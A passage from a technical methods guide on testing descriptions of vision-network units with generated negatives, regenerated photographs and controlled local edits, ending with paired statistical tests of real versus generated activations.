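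The 70% may include findings with a real concept effect, because the scoring was strict. Golbari and colleagues compared a voxel's average response to concept images with its responses to the ten related images that activated it most, out of roughly 80 to 100. If both kinds of image had the same bell-shaped distribution of responses, those top ten would average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so a voxel with a real but smaller preference for the concept would fail. The figure also can't be applied to units in a vision network, since a voxel pools the activity of many neurons. An experimenter who adopts this scoring should report the average over each kind of negative as well as the result for the hardest ones.

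### Positive and neutral images in MAIA

MAIA is an automated system in which a vision-language model runs experiments on a unit and writes a description of it. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) evaluated MAIA by comparing its descriptions with those of MILAN and human experts. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for neutral images, such as "a red bus" or "a field of flowers". The three descriptions of each unit therefore gave a pool of 42 prompts. For each description, a second instance of GPT-4 chose the seven prompts in the pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst, and the researchers measured the unit's activation on the images generated from these prompts.

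These are the average activations for MAIA's own descriptions in some of the layers tested:

| Network and layer | Positive images | Neutral images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, first convolution | 7.28 | 3.53 | 3.75 |
| ResNet-152, block 1 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-152, block 4 | 7.10 | 1.74 | 5.36 |
| CLIP image encoder, block 1 | 2.10 | 2.07 | 0.03 |
| CLIP image encoder, block 4 | 4.90 | 1.39 | 3.51 |

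In block 1 of CLIP's encoder, positive images averaged 2.10 and neutral images averaged 2.07, so the positive average alone is little evidence of a response to the described concepts. The human experts' descriptions did no better in the early blocks. In block 2 of the same encoder, they averaged 2.22 on positive images and 2.81 on neutral ones, the opposite of what accurate descriptions should produce.

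Because both sets are generated, a high score can't come from the source effect alone. But the neutral images are the easiest negatives available, since GPT-4 picked the prompts that fitted the description worst. A unit that responds to any patterned fabric could score very well under the description "polka dots". Rott Shaham and colleagues also point out that the test is informative only if the competing descriptions lead to relevant prompts. If all three descriptions miss what the unit responds to, the pool of images probably misses it too.

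Seven images per set are enough for averages over many units, but they are a small sample for judging a single unit. If activations within each set have a standard deviation of s, the difference between the means of two sets of seven independent images has a standard error of about 0.53s.

### The SemanticLens score

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses every other label in a list as a negative. The researchers generated 40 images for each label with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and calculated the unit's mean activation on each set. If mₖ is the unit's mean for label k, the score is

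$$\text{score}_k=\frac{m_k-m_{\text{low}}}{m_{\text{high}}-m_{\text{low}}}$$

where "low" and "high" mark the labels with the unit's lowest and highest means. The weakest label scores 0 and the strongest scores 1. If the generator raises every activation by the same amount, that amount cancels, and so does any common scaling. A long list also contains near misses without anyone having to think of them. ImageNet's 1,000 class names include many similar dog breeds, and a second list of 1,344 labels added object parts, colours and textures.

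The score depends heavily on the layer. With the longer list, randomly assigned labels averaged 0.086 in the last block of a ResNet50 and 0.505 in the first. The paper attributes this to the labels suiting early layers poorly, which leaves a small gap between the weakest and strongest label. That can't be the whole reason, because the formula divides by the gap. The shape of the distribution matters more. A random label usually scores near 0 when a unit responds strongly to a few labels and weakly to the rest, but it scores about 0.5 on average when the unit's mean responses are spread evenly between the two extremes, however wide the gap is.

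A score should be compared with the random-label baseline from the same layer. INVERT's labels scored 0.595 in the first block and 0.343 in the last. The last block's result is better despite the lower score, because it is 0.26 above the baseline, compared with only 0.09 in the first block.

One label always scores 1, even for a unit that responds to none of the listed concepts. The score can rank competing descriptions, but it doesn't measure how much the concept changes the unit's activation, so the experimenter should also report the unscaled difference.

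### CoSy's random descriptions as generated negatives

Kopf and colleagues also tested generated images of the wrong concept, to confirm that wrong descriptions get low scores. They scored 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers with generated images of a randomly selected class. The controls were photographs, as usual in CoSy, and the generated images were unrelated to the unit's class, so the scores also estimate the source effect.

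The average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49, depending on the classifier, and between 0.49 and 0.52 in a second version that excluded the target class. If images raised the activations of most output units merely because they were generated, these averages would be clearly above 0.5. With 50 units, the standard error of each average is about 0.03, so a large average source effect on output units is unlikely.

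The results for single units are much less reassuring. The standard deviation across units was between 0.21 and 0.24, so an AUC of 0.25 or 0.75 would have been nothing unusual. The small number of images can't explain this. For 50 independent images and a very large control set with the same distribution of activations, the standard deviation of the AUC is only

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{12\times 50}}\approx 0.04$$

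Most of the spread must therefore come from real differences in how the units respond. Some of these differences don't depend on the generator. An output unit for beagles will probably respond more strongly to generated foxhounds than to most photographs, and less strongly to generated lorries, but it would respond similarly to photographs of foxhounds and lorries. Some units may also respond more or less strongly to images because they are generated, and testing each unit with a single random class can't separate the two explanations.

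A better version would show every unit one generated image from each of several hundred classes. Differences between classes would then largely average out, leaving something close to each unit's own source effect. This would take little compute, because the same images work for every unit in the network. The test is more important for hidden units than for output units, because researchers have found lower activations on generated images in hidden layers.

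### Prompts with "no" or "without"

A prompt such as "a dress without polka dots" is a bad way to generate a negative, because image generators often draw what the prompt excludes.

In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) measured this with pairs of prompts, such as one for a lit lamp and one for an unlit lamp. Both prompts in a pair used the same seed where the generator allowed it. The researchers ran three open generators, including FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, on about 152,000 pairs each, and three commercial generators on smaller samples. Three automatic checkers then scored how clearly the concept appeared in each image.

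The concept appeared under both prompts in 8% to 19% of pairs, and the negated prompt only partly suppressed it in another 9% to 25%. Many of the remaining pairs could not be classified because the concept was too faint even when requested. On a scale where 1 means the concept always appears when requested and never when excluded, the open generators scored below 0.04 and the two best commercial ones about 0.09. This score also falls when a generator draws the concept weakly, so the percentages better measure how often negation fails.

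*NegT2IBench* (2026) found a similar problem with 4,800 prompts and eleven generator configurations. In 41.5% of the failed statements, the image showed an attribute or relation that the prompt had forbidden. Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder trained to handle negation raised its accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

Such failures make a true description look worse and the generator look more disruptive. If 19% of the negatives in the worked example contained dots as clear as those in the concept images, G− would rise from 0.60 to about 0.66. The concept effect would fall from 0.75 to 0.61 and the source effect would rise from 1.00 to 1.14, although the unit had not changed.

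The remedy is to describe what the image should contain without mentioning the concept, as in "a plain red dress". Golbari and colleagues had their language model check that no prompt for a related concept mentioned the target. The same applies to edits. Rott Shaham and colleagues instructed MAIA to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt instead of removing it, because their editing model handled removals badly. Replacements also failed sometimes, especially unusual ones such as turning a person into a vase.

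Many diffusion tools have a separate field for unwanted content, which works differently from a negation in the prompt. If the experimenter fills it in only for the images without the concept, the two sets of images no longer come from the same procedure. It is safer to leave the field empty for both sets, or to enter the same text for both without mentioning the concept.

### Checking that the concept is absent

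Good prompts reduce the number of negative images that contain the concept but don't eliminate them, so someone has to check the images. It is harder to confirm that a concept is absent than that it is present, because even a small instance in the background disqualifies an image, such as a polka-dot cushion when the concept is polka dots.

Vision-language models also handle negation badly, so the checker should be asked whether the concept is present. Gautam and colleagues always asked their checkers about the concept, whichever prompt had produced the image. *Know "No" Better* (2025) has useful examples of paired questions. For "a classroom with no desks", the first question is whether the image shows a classroom, and the second is whether it contains desks. A good negative gets a yes to the first and a no to the second. The first question is needed because a generator can also avoid drawing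 desks by drawing something other than a classroom.

Some checkers accept images more easily than others. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) used two vision-language models to score images of scenes that break an ordinary rule of cause and effect. In preliminary tests, one of the models, Qwen3-VL, gave high scores to some images that showed the ordinary scene instead, and the researchers had to give it stricter instructions. Golbari and colleagues used a model from the same family to confirm that the concept was absent. Asking the checker what is in the image, rather than whether the image meets the request, should reduce the risk of wrongly accepting an image. To measure how often a checker misses the concept, the experimenter can test it on images that people have confirmed contain the concept, including some in which the concept is small.

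### Replacements add new content

Replacing a concept may also introduce new ones, because something else has to fill the space. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about natural images in general. When a striped dress replaces a polka-dot dress, the change in activation reflects both the loss of the dots and the addition of the stripes. The effect of the dots will look too small if stripes also activate the unit, and too large if stripes suppress it.

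Using several replacements for each scene helps show whether a drop in activation comes from losing the concept or from what replaced it. If the activation drops by a similar amount whether the dotted dress becomes plain, striped or flowered, the loss of the dots is the most likely cause. If it drops only for stripes, the stripes are probably responsible. Removing a concept from a real photograph raises the same problem, along with others specific to editing.

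### Units that respond to missing concepts

Some units activate more when a concept is missing. Hesse and colleagues say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation while the rest of the input stays the same. Such a unit can arise from a negative weight on the concept and a source of positive activation, such as a second concept or a constant bias. In one example, features of Leonbergers, a dog breed, suppress a channel that responds to features of Border Collies, which presumably helps the network tell the two breeds apart.

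To find out how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 photographs that most activated each unit in the final layer of a network and pasted a small patch into a random corner. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with patches selected because they activated the unit least. The difference between selected and random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. Because the researchers selected the patches for their low activation, the result shows that nearly every unit has something that suppresses it, but not that responding to absence is the main function of most units.

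If a description such as "no Leonberger" is correct, images with a Leonberger should give lower activations than images without one, so the concept effect should be negative and the AUC below 0.5. *Letting the neural code speak* reverses the expected sign in the same way for suppressed neurons, predicting that responses to images of the suppressing content will fall in the lower tail of the responses to photographs. A standard CoSy test would use "no Leonberger" in the prompt, which would quite possibly produce images of Leonbergers, and would then reject the description because the activations were low.

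The test also needs images containing something that activates the unit. Otherwise, its activation is already near zero and a Leonberger can't lower it much. The experimenter should compare Border Collies beside Leonbergers with Border Collies beside a dog that isn't a Leonberger, so that both sets show two animals. Many networks also apply a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and hides any suppression below zero, so it is better to record the activation before this step.

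A NOT term in a unit's description is weak evidence that the concept suppresses the unit. Some older methods add these terms because the unit's active regions don't overlap with the concept in a set of photographs. Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of concepts that one of these methods had marked with NOT, and activations fell no further than with random patches. In VGG19, the averages were 2.51 and 2.53.

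Suppression matters for ordinary descriptions too, because near misses often suppress a unit. Suppose a unit averages 0.90 on generated Border Collies, 0.60 on unrelated generated images and 0.30 on generated Leonbergers. A comparison with Leonbergers alone gives a concept effect of 0.60, but half of that comes from Leonbergers pushing the activation down. Pooling all the negatives into one average would hide this, so each kind of negative needs its own mean.

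## Regenerating and editing real photographs

Even a detailed text prompt leaves the exact layout of a scene to the generator. The experimenter can hold much more fixed by starting from a photograph. Regeneration redraws the whole photograph, slightly or heavily, and shows how much redrawing it takes to change the unit's activation. A local edit redraws only one part, such as a polka-dot dress, and keeps the rest of the scene.

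### How image-to-image generation works

The method goes back to *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021), which turned crude coloured strokes into realistic pictures. A diffusion model normally starts from pure noise, but *SDEdit* added a limited amount of noise to the strokes and had the model remove it. Noise hides fine detail before it hides large shapes and colours, so the finished picture keeps the arrangement of the strokes and gets its detail from the model.

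The original version used no text and worked directly on pixels. Latent diffusion models such as SDXL also need an encoder and a decoder, which gives four steps:

1. The encoder compresses the photograph into a latent grid, z.
2. The software adds Gaussian noise to the grid, and the strength determines how much.
3. The denoiser removes the noise in several steps while following the prompt.
4. The decoder expands the finished grid into an image.

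In models trained with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, step 2 can be a simple mixture of the photograph's grid and noise ε:

$$z_s=(1-s)\,z+s\,\varepsilon$$

Here s is the strength. At 0.2 the mixture is mostly photograph, and at 1 none of the photograph is left. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from 60% photograph and 40% noise and then takes 20 denoising steps. Its formula uses the photograph's share instead of the noise's, so its setting of 0.6 is a strength of 0.4. SDXL and other older models add noise on a different schedule, so the same strength can add different amounts of noise in different models.

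Meng and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the output x̂ can move from the input x. If σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and d is the number of pixel values, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2\le\sigma^2\left(C\sigma^2+d+2\sqrt{-d\log\delta}-2\log\delta\right)$$

where C is an upper limit on the squared output of the network that steers the denoising. More noise raises the limit, as one would expect. But the formula covers only the total distance between pixel values, and a slight change of grain across the whole image can add up to the same distance as the loss of a polka-dot tie. The strength is therefore a poor guide to whether the concept has survived, and the experimenter has to look at the images.

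For strokes, strengths between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well, because the model needs some freedom to turn a drawing into something realistic. A photograph is realistic from the start and needs no such minimum. (*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* used 0.35.)

Most current editing models instead encode the source image into tokens and place these next to the noisy tokens of the new image, as *Instruction-Based Video Editing by Repurposing an Image Editing Model* (2026) explains. The source then influences every denoising step, and the user types an instruction such as "make the dress plain red". One recent example is Qwen Image 2.1, which has 7 billion parameters and public weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, the ranking site AI Arena places it first among open-weight editors.

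Editors of this kind suit local changes. To regenerate a photograph in graded steps, the experimenter needs a model that can start from a partly noised copy and whose encoder and decoder can run on their own. In practice, this requires a model with open weights, since commercial interfaces usually return only finished images.

### A graded series for each photograph

A regenerated image differs from its photograph for several reasons at once. A series of six images separates these reasons, because each step adds one more source of change.

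| Image | What is new at this step |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| Encode and decode, no denoising | Loss of fine detail; traces of the decoder |
| Low strength, such as 0.2 | Traces of the denoiser; redrawn texture |
| Middle strength, such as 0.5 | Changes to small objects, patterns and outlines |
| High strength, such as 0.8 | Changes to whole objects and their positions |
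| Caption alone | Everything that the caption leaves open |

The three strengths are starting points. The right values depend on the model, and the experimenter should choose them by looking at a few photographs from a separate set.

The encode-and-decode image is easy to overlook. At zero strength, a pixel-based model returns the input unchanged, but a latent model still compresses it with the encoder and expands it with the decoder. The safest way to get this image is to call the encoder and decoder directly.

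Everything else should stay the same across the series. The experimenter first crops the photograph to a size the encoder accepts without resizing, and saves all six images with matched compression. The caption, the guidance setting and the number of denoising steps in the full schedule also stay fixed. The caption should name the concept, or the dots may disappear at high strength simply because the prompt doesn't mention them. But the caption can also make the dots larger or neater than they were in the photograph. Repeating the low and middle strengths with an empty prompt shows how much of the change comes from the text. These are ordinary precautions, and no study has measured how much each one affects unit activations.

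### Reading the curve

Plotting activation at each step of the series shows where the change happens. The invented values below are averages for two units over the same 100 photographs of polka dots. The last column is the share of the image that the dots cover.

| Image | Unit A | Unit B | Area of dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Encode and decode | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20% |
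| Strength 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 20% |
| Strength 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 22% |
| Strength 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 31% |
| Caption alone | 0.90 | 0.90 | 45% |

Comparing only the photographs with the images made from captions would show the same difference of 0.50 for both units. The series shows that the causes differ. For unit A, 80% of the change occurs at the encode-and-decode step, where the content is still the same. Unit B's activation hardly changes until the content drifts, and it stays at about twice the area of the dots throughout. Unit B therefore responds to dots in the same way in every image, and its activation changes because the generator has drawn more of them.

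The remedy for unit B is to match object size. For unit A, the next step is to run photographs without dots through the same autoencoder. If their average response also rises by 0.40, say from 0.10 to 0.50, the autoencoder adds the same amount whatever the image shows, and comparing against generated negatives will remove that increase. If the average stays at 0.10, the autoencoder strengthens the response to dots in particular, which is an interaction that generated negatives can't remove.

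Other units' activations may stay level at the encode-and-decode step but change at low strength, before the content visibly changes. The denoiser is then the likely cause. A flat curve suggests that the generator is harmless for that unit, at least up to the strength where the dots change, but an average can also be flat because activation rises for some photographs and falls for others. Plotting a few individual photographs as well would reveal this.

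### What the autoencoder alone leaves in an image

The best evidence on the encode-and-decode step comes from research on detecting generated images. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) wanted training pairs that differed only in the generator's traces. They passed 179,257 photographs through the autoencoder of an early latent diffusion model, without any denoising, and trained a ResNet-50 to tell the results from the originals. In their best version, each training batch contained both images of a pair, cropped identically.

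They then tested the detector on fully generated images from six groups of generators. It detected at least 99% of the images in every group and misclassified about 0.2% of real images. The detector had not been trained on any denoiser output, so the autoencoder's traces alone were enough to identify these generators' images.

The traces also have little to do with what an image shows. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the photographs with 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs and passed them through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder. A detector trained on the patterns still caught at least 98% of the images in each group, although it wrongly flagged about 15% of the real ones. Subtracting G− works best for traces of this kind.

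The traces left by reconstruction depend on the autoencoder. The same detector caught only 26% of images from FLUX.1-dev, whose latent grid has 16 channels, compared with 4 in most versions of Stable Diffusion. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* uses the term "artifact bias" for this dependence, in which a detector trained on pairs made with one autoencoder learns only that autoencoder's traces. If a unit's response doesn't change when photographs pass through SDXL's autoencoder, that is no evidence about FLUX's, so the experimenter should use the autoencoder of the generator that made the test images.

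Autoencoders also differ in how much information they lose. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) compares three of them on photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. Its figures correspond to a typical error per pixel value of about 13 out of 255 for SDXL, 9 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 8 for FLUX.1-dev. SDXL, which CoSy uses, therefore alters photographs the most of these three. Newer models need to be measured separately. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an autoencoder that shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16, twice as much as the other three, but stores more channels at each position to compensate.

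Another result from Sundara Rajan's team affects how to interpret a jump at the first step. When they randomly compressed, resized, blurred and recoloured the test images, the detector's accuracy on the six groups fell to between 69% and 91%. Many classifiers shrink their input to 224 by 224 pixels, which may remove some of the traces before the first layer. The series should use the network's normal preprocessing, because that determines what the unit can respond to.

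The autoencoder can also remove detail from a photograph. Reconstructions of WebP photographs may lack the original compression marks, which the detector learned to associate with real photographs. Similarly, if a unit's activation changes after encoding and decoding, the cause may be the loss of compression marks or sensor noise rather than something the decoder added. To tell these apart, the experimenter can slightly blur or denoise the photograph with ordinary software and check whether the activation changes in the same way.

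### What denoising adds

*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* compared autoencoder reconstructions with images that had also gone through denoising. The researchers gave photographs to the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which normally redraws a region the user has marked. They left the mask empty, so the model regenerated the same content. They then trained one detector on the regenerated images, one on autoencoder reconstructions and one on images generated from matching text.

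| Generated training images | AUC | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| From matching text | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| Autoencoder only | 94.6% | 80.7% |
| Autoencoder and denoising | 94.7% | 81.4% |

Averaged over ten test sets, training on pairs with the same content improved accuracy by nearly 20 points but AUC by only about one. The detector trained on text-matched images already ranked generated images above real ones almost as well, and its main weakness was a threshold that didn't carry over to new sources. Similarly, an activation threshold chosen on one kind of image may not work on another.

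Adding the denoising steps changed accuracy little on average, but the effect varied by source. Accuracy rose from 62% to 90% for images from Adobe's Firefly and fell from 98% to 87% for images collected from Facebook. The frequency content of the images is stronger evidence that denoising leaves its own traces. Averaged over 2,000 images, the fully regenerated images differed from photographs even at the lowest frequencies, and they differed more at low frequencies than the autoencoder's reconstructions did. Shrinking an image removes mostly high frequencies, so the denoiser's traces may reach a unit even when the decoder's do not.

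All this evidence comes from detectors, so only the graded series can show whether a particular unit responds to the traces.

### Local edits and the change they measure

Regenerating a photograph shows how a unit reacts to the generator, but it doesn't measure the effect of the concept, because the concept is meant to stay in the image. To measure that effect, the experimenter can add the concept to a photograph or replace it with something else. Comparing the edited photograph with the original is misleading, because the edited version has also passed through an autoencoder and a denoiser. The test therefore needs a control edit that goes through the same process without changing the concept.

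For one photograph, let x be the activation on the original, c the activation after the concept edit and k the activation after the control edit. The estimate is the first change minus the second:

$$E=(c-x)-(k-x)=c-k$$

The original cancels out, so the estimate compares two edited images. The original is still worth measuring because k − x is how much the editing process alone changes the unit's response.

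Suppose a photograph of a woman in a polka-dot dress activates a unit at 1.00. Replacing the dress with a plain one lowers the activation to 0.35, and a control edit lowers it to 0.85. E is then 0.35 − 0.85 = −0.50, so the dots account for 0.50 of the 0.65 drop and the editing process for the other 0.15. Without the control, the whole drop would seem to come from the dots.

This result depends on the choice of control. The simplest is an instruction to change nothing, which *Déjà-VAE* (2026) includes as a no-op test alongside long chains of real edits. This control accounts for encoding, decoding and general redrawing, but not for the disturbance of replacing a whole dress. If it gave 0.92 in the example, the effect of the dots would be 0.57. Some editors may also treat the instruction as a special case and alter the image less than in a real edit.

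Another option is to change something of similar size elsewhere in the photograph, for instance by replacing one plain cushion with another. This leaves the dots unchanged but still disturbs the image by redrawing a region. The new cushion can also affect the unit, so several different control edits are better than one.

The closest control replaces the dress with a different polka-dot dress. It matches the concept edit in location, size and kind of object, and differs mainly in whether the new dress has dots. But the editor draws the new dots, which may be larger or more regular than the photographed ones. Comparing this control with the cushion control would show whether that affects the results.

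Adding a concept to a photograph also measures something slightly different from replacing one already there. Adding dots to a plain dress tests the unit on dots the editor has drawn, while replacing photographed dots, with a control that leaves them untouched, tests it on real dots. Replacement is therefore a more direct test of whether the description holds for photographs, but it needs photographs of the concept, which are often unavailable.

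### Masks and original pixels

An editor can change parts of the image that the instruction doesn't mention. Zeng and colleagues solve this in *CLEAR* by pasting the original pixels back. If M is a mask with the value 1 inside the edited region and 0 elsewhere, the final image is

$$x_{\text{final}}=M\,x_{\text{edited}}+(1-M)\,x_{\text{original}}$$

Outside the mask, the result is identical to the photograph, so any change in activation must come from inside the mask or from its border. Real and generated pixels meet at the border and may form a visible edge, so the concept edit and the control edit should use masks of the same shape wherever possible. The inpainting experiments also restored the original backgrounds, but they used an object's exact outline when replacing it with one of the same category and a rectangle when the category changed. In a unit test, this mismatch would mix the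 effect of the concept with that of the mask.

Masks can also be too small. menow.fr's *FLUX 3.1 Image veut retoucher un détail sans refaire toute votre photo* describes an editor, released on December 3, 2026, that lets users mark the area to change. It warns that a tight mask can leave a shadow or reflection of the old colour. For example, a polka-dot dress may still be visible in a mirror after the edit, which would make the concept's effect look smaller than it is.

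*CLEAR* is designed to find a realistic change that alters a classifier's decision, so it uses the classifier's gradients to choose the region and guide the edit. This approach is unsuitable for testing descriptions because an edit guided by the tested unit's gradients would lower the unit's activation whether or not the description was correct. The editor should receive only the instruction and the mask.

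### Editing failures

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that InstructPix2Pix, the editing model MAIA uses, had trouble with removals and unusual replacements, and typically failed when an instruction depended on the position of one object relative to another. They report that these errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong conclusion about a unit.

MAIA's rule of replacing a concept instead of removing it still makes sense with newer editors, regardless of their quality. "Replace the polka-dot dress with a plain red dress" specifies the result, but given "remove the polka dots", an editor might produce a plain dress in one photograph and a striped one in the next.

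MAIA's tool generates an image from text and then edits it, so both the unedited and edited images are generated. Comparing them avoids the difference between photographs and generated images, but provides no evidence about photographs. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that uses edits mainly to find a hypothesis. It then tests the hypothesis on newly generated images with and without the suspected attribute, and starts again if the scores don't differ enough. In one run, the agent first concluded that a model recognized teddy bears by their educational settings, but the new images suggested that the model relied on a child interacting with the bear.

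The benchmark that Li and colleagues built for this agent could also help test an editing procedure. It contains 130 artificial models whose behaviour the researchers know because they designed it. Each model detects an object and multiplies its score by a fixed factor if a chosen attribute is missing. Suppose the score is 0.80 and the factor is 0.5. An edit that removes only the attribute should then give 0.40. If the average after editing is 0.55, some edits have probably failed or changed something else. The check is imperfect because the artificial models contain a real object detector, which may respond to traces of the generator.

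Failed edits usually make a concept effect look smaller. If 20% of the concept edits in the dress example left the dots in place, and the unit responded to those images as it did to the controls, the estimate would shrink from 0.50 to 0.40. The experimenter should check both kinds of edit for the concept, drop a photograph if either edit fails, and report how often this happens. The decision to drop a photograph must not depend on the unit's activation.

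### Measuring whether the rest of the image survived

Current editors still make unrequested changes. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) measures these changes by comparing the objects and background that should stay the same before and after the edit, using pixel differences and the features of a vision network. Its method for confining edits raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score by 5.27 points for objects and 3.18 for background, so the original editor had altered content that it could have kept.

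Repeated editing makes this worse. *ACEdit* (2026) had a vision-language model rate from 1 to 5 how well images kept their unedited content over a series of edits. The base editor scored 3.03 and the improved method 3.85. A single edit probably does less damage than these scores suggest, so every edit should start from the original photograph, not an already edited one.

Making an edit well can conflict with preserving the source image. In *DuET*, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026) found that editors produced more complete and natural edits when part of the denoising was done without the source image, but preserved slightly less of the source. A benchmark score for how well an editor follows instructions is therefore a poor basis for choosing one. For a unit test, an editor that makes a slightly unconvincing plain dress and leaves the room unchanged is probably better.

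Standard image similarity measures work poorly on whole edited images because they penalize the intended change as much as unintended ones. *Agent Banana* (2026) therefore measures only the background. But it defines the background as the pixels that changed by less than a threshold, which can hide the worst errors. If the editor repaints a wall, the wall is treated as part of the edit and excluded from the score. The experimenter should mask the object before editing, following its outline in the photograph.

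Automatic judges can help screen large numbers of edits. *CoCoEdit* (2026) gives a vision-language model both images and the mask, and prompts it to check for colour shifts, bleeding, blur, noise and distortion outside the mask. *GEditBench v2* (2026) uses a judge to pick which of two edits better preserved everything outside the target, which is useful for choosing an editor. Neither method measures whether the remaining damage affects the unit. Depending on the unit, a faint colour shift may change its activation a great deal, and a repainted wall may not change it at all.

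The masks allow a more direct test that reverses the usual pasting. The experimenter pastes the original polka-dot dress back into the edited image, leaving the edited surroundings in place. If the photograph gives 1.00 and this composite gives 0.93, damage outside the mask accounts for about 0.07, apart from any effect of the new border. The test requires no new generated images and measures the damage in the same units as the concept effect.

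## Comparing activations within real and generated pairs

Captioning and regeneration both produce pairs of images with the same content, one photographed and one generated. The difference between a unit's activations on the two images shows how the change of source affects it. This works only if the way the experimenter picked the pairs doesn't itself create a difference. That mistake is easy to make and affects part of the main study of such pairs.

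### Plotting the pairs and estimating the shift

The analysis starts with a scatter plot for each unit. Each point is one pair, with the photograph's activation on the horizontal axis and the generated image's activation on the vertical axis. If the source makes no difference, the points scatter around the diagonal. A band parallel to the diagonal means that generated images raise or lower the activation by a constant amount. If most points lie on the diagonal and a few lie far below it, the generator probably rendered those few images badly, and the experimenter should look at them before calculating anything.

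A band flatter than the diagonal is harder to interpret, because it appears whenever the two activations correlate imperfectly, even if the image source has no effect. Plotting the difference within each pair against the pair's average activation helps. Imperfect correlation alone produces no slope in this plot if activations vary about as much across the real images as across the generated ones.

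The next step is to estimate the mean shift. For n pairs with photograph activations rᵢ and generated activations gᵢ,

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i-r_i),\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},\qquad s_d^2=s_r^2+s_g^2-2\rho\,s_r s_g$$

where s_r and s_g are the standard deviations of the two sets, s_d is the standard deviation of the differences, and ρ is the correlation within pairs. When all the images contain the concept, the mean shift estimates G+ minus R+.

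Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and ρ is 0.6. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.09. Two unrelated sets of 100 images would give 0.14, so pairing makes the estimate more precise with the same number of images. For skewed differences, a bootstrap interval is safer. The experimenter redraws the pairs many times with replacement and takes the range of the middle 95% of the resulting means.

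### Checking whether the ranking survives

A unit's activation can shift by the same amount on every image without changing the order of the images by activation. To check the order, the experimenter ranks the photographs by activation, ranks the generated images separately, and correlates the two sets of ranks. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical.

The rank correlation can be low for reasons other than the generator, since two photographs of different kitchens with the same objects would also get different ranks. It therefore needs a baseline, such as the correlation between two photographs with similar content, or between two images generated from the same caption with different seeds.

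There is some evidence that correlations between units largely persist on generated images. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched units across two vision networks when their activations rose and fell together on the same images. With 25,000 to 50,000 generated images, the procedure found about 93% as many matches as with photographs. The overlap (matches found with both kinds of image, divided by all matches found with either) was roughly 0.8. So for every 100 matches found with photographs, about 86 reappeared with generated images, and about 7 new ones turned up. Adding a constant to a unit's activations doesn't change its correlations, so every unit could still be somewhat more or less active on generated images.

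### The signed-rank test and its effect size

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the differences lean in one direction. It ranks them by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately.

Suppose six pairs have differences of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. Ignoring sign, the largest difference gets rank 6 and the smallest gets rank 1. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 6 + 5 + 4 + 1 = 16, and those of the negative differences add up to 2 + 3 = 5. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, 10 of the 64 possible sign patterns would give a positive sum of 16 or more. The one-sided p-value is therefore 0.16, which is weak evidence of a shift.

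The rank-biserial correlation turns the same sums into an effect size:

$$r_{rb}=\frac{W^{+}-W^{-}}{W^{+}+W^{-}}=\frac{16-5}{21}=0.52$$

The statistic runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently the differences go in the same direction. Even a tiny shift in every pair gives a value of 1, so the experimenter should also report the mean shift.

Because the test uses ranks, one extreme pair can't dominate the result. But it assumes that the differences are symmetric around their centre, so a strongly skewed set can produce a significant result even when the median difference is zero. The usual version also drops pairs with no difference. Many units output exactly zero for most images, so for those units the result may reflect only a small share of the pairs.

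### Showing that two sets agree

A non-significant result doesn't show that a unit responds equally to both kinds of image, since the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. That claim needs an equivalence test, which checks the confidence interval against a limit set in advance. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the simplest version, which consists of two one-sided tests. With Δ as the limit, the experimenter calculates

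$$t_L=\frac{\bar d+\Delta}{s_d/\sqrt n},\qquad t_U=\frac{\bar d-\Delta}{s_d/\sqrt n}$$

If t_L is high enough to rule out a shift of −Δ or lower, and t_U is low enough to rule out a shift of Δ or higher, the two sets are equivalent for practical purposes. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies between −Δ and Δ.

Combined with an ordinary test against zero, this gives four possible outcomes. The table continues the example above, with Δ set at 0.20.

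| Pairs | Mean shift | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
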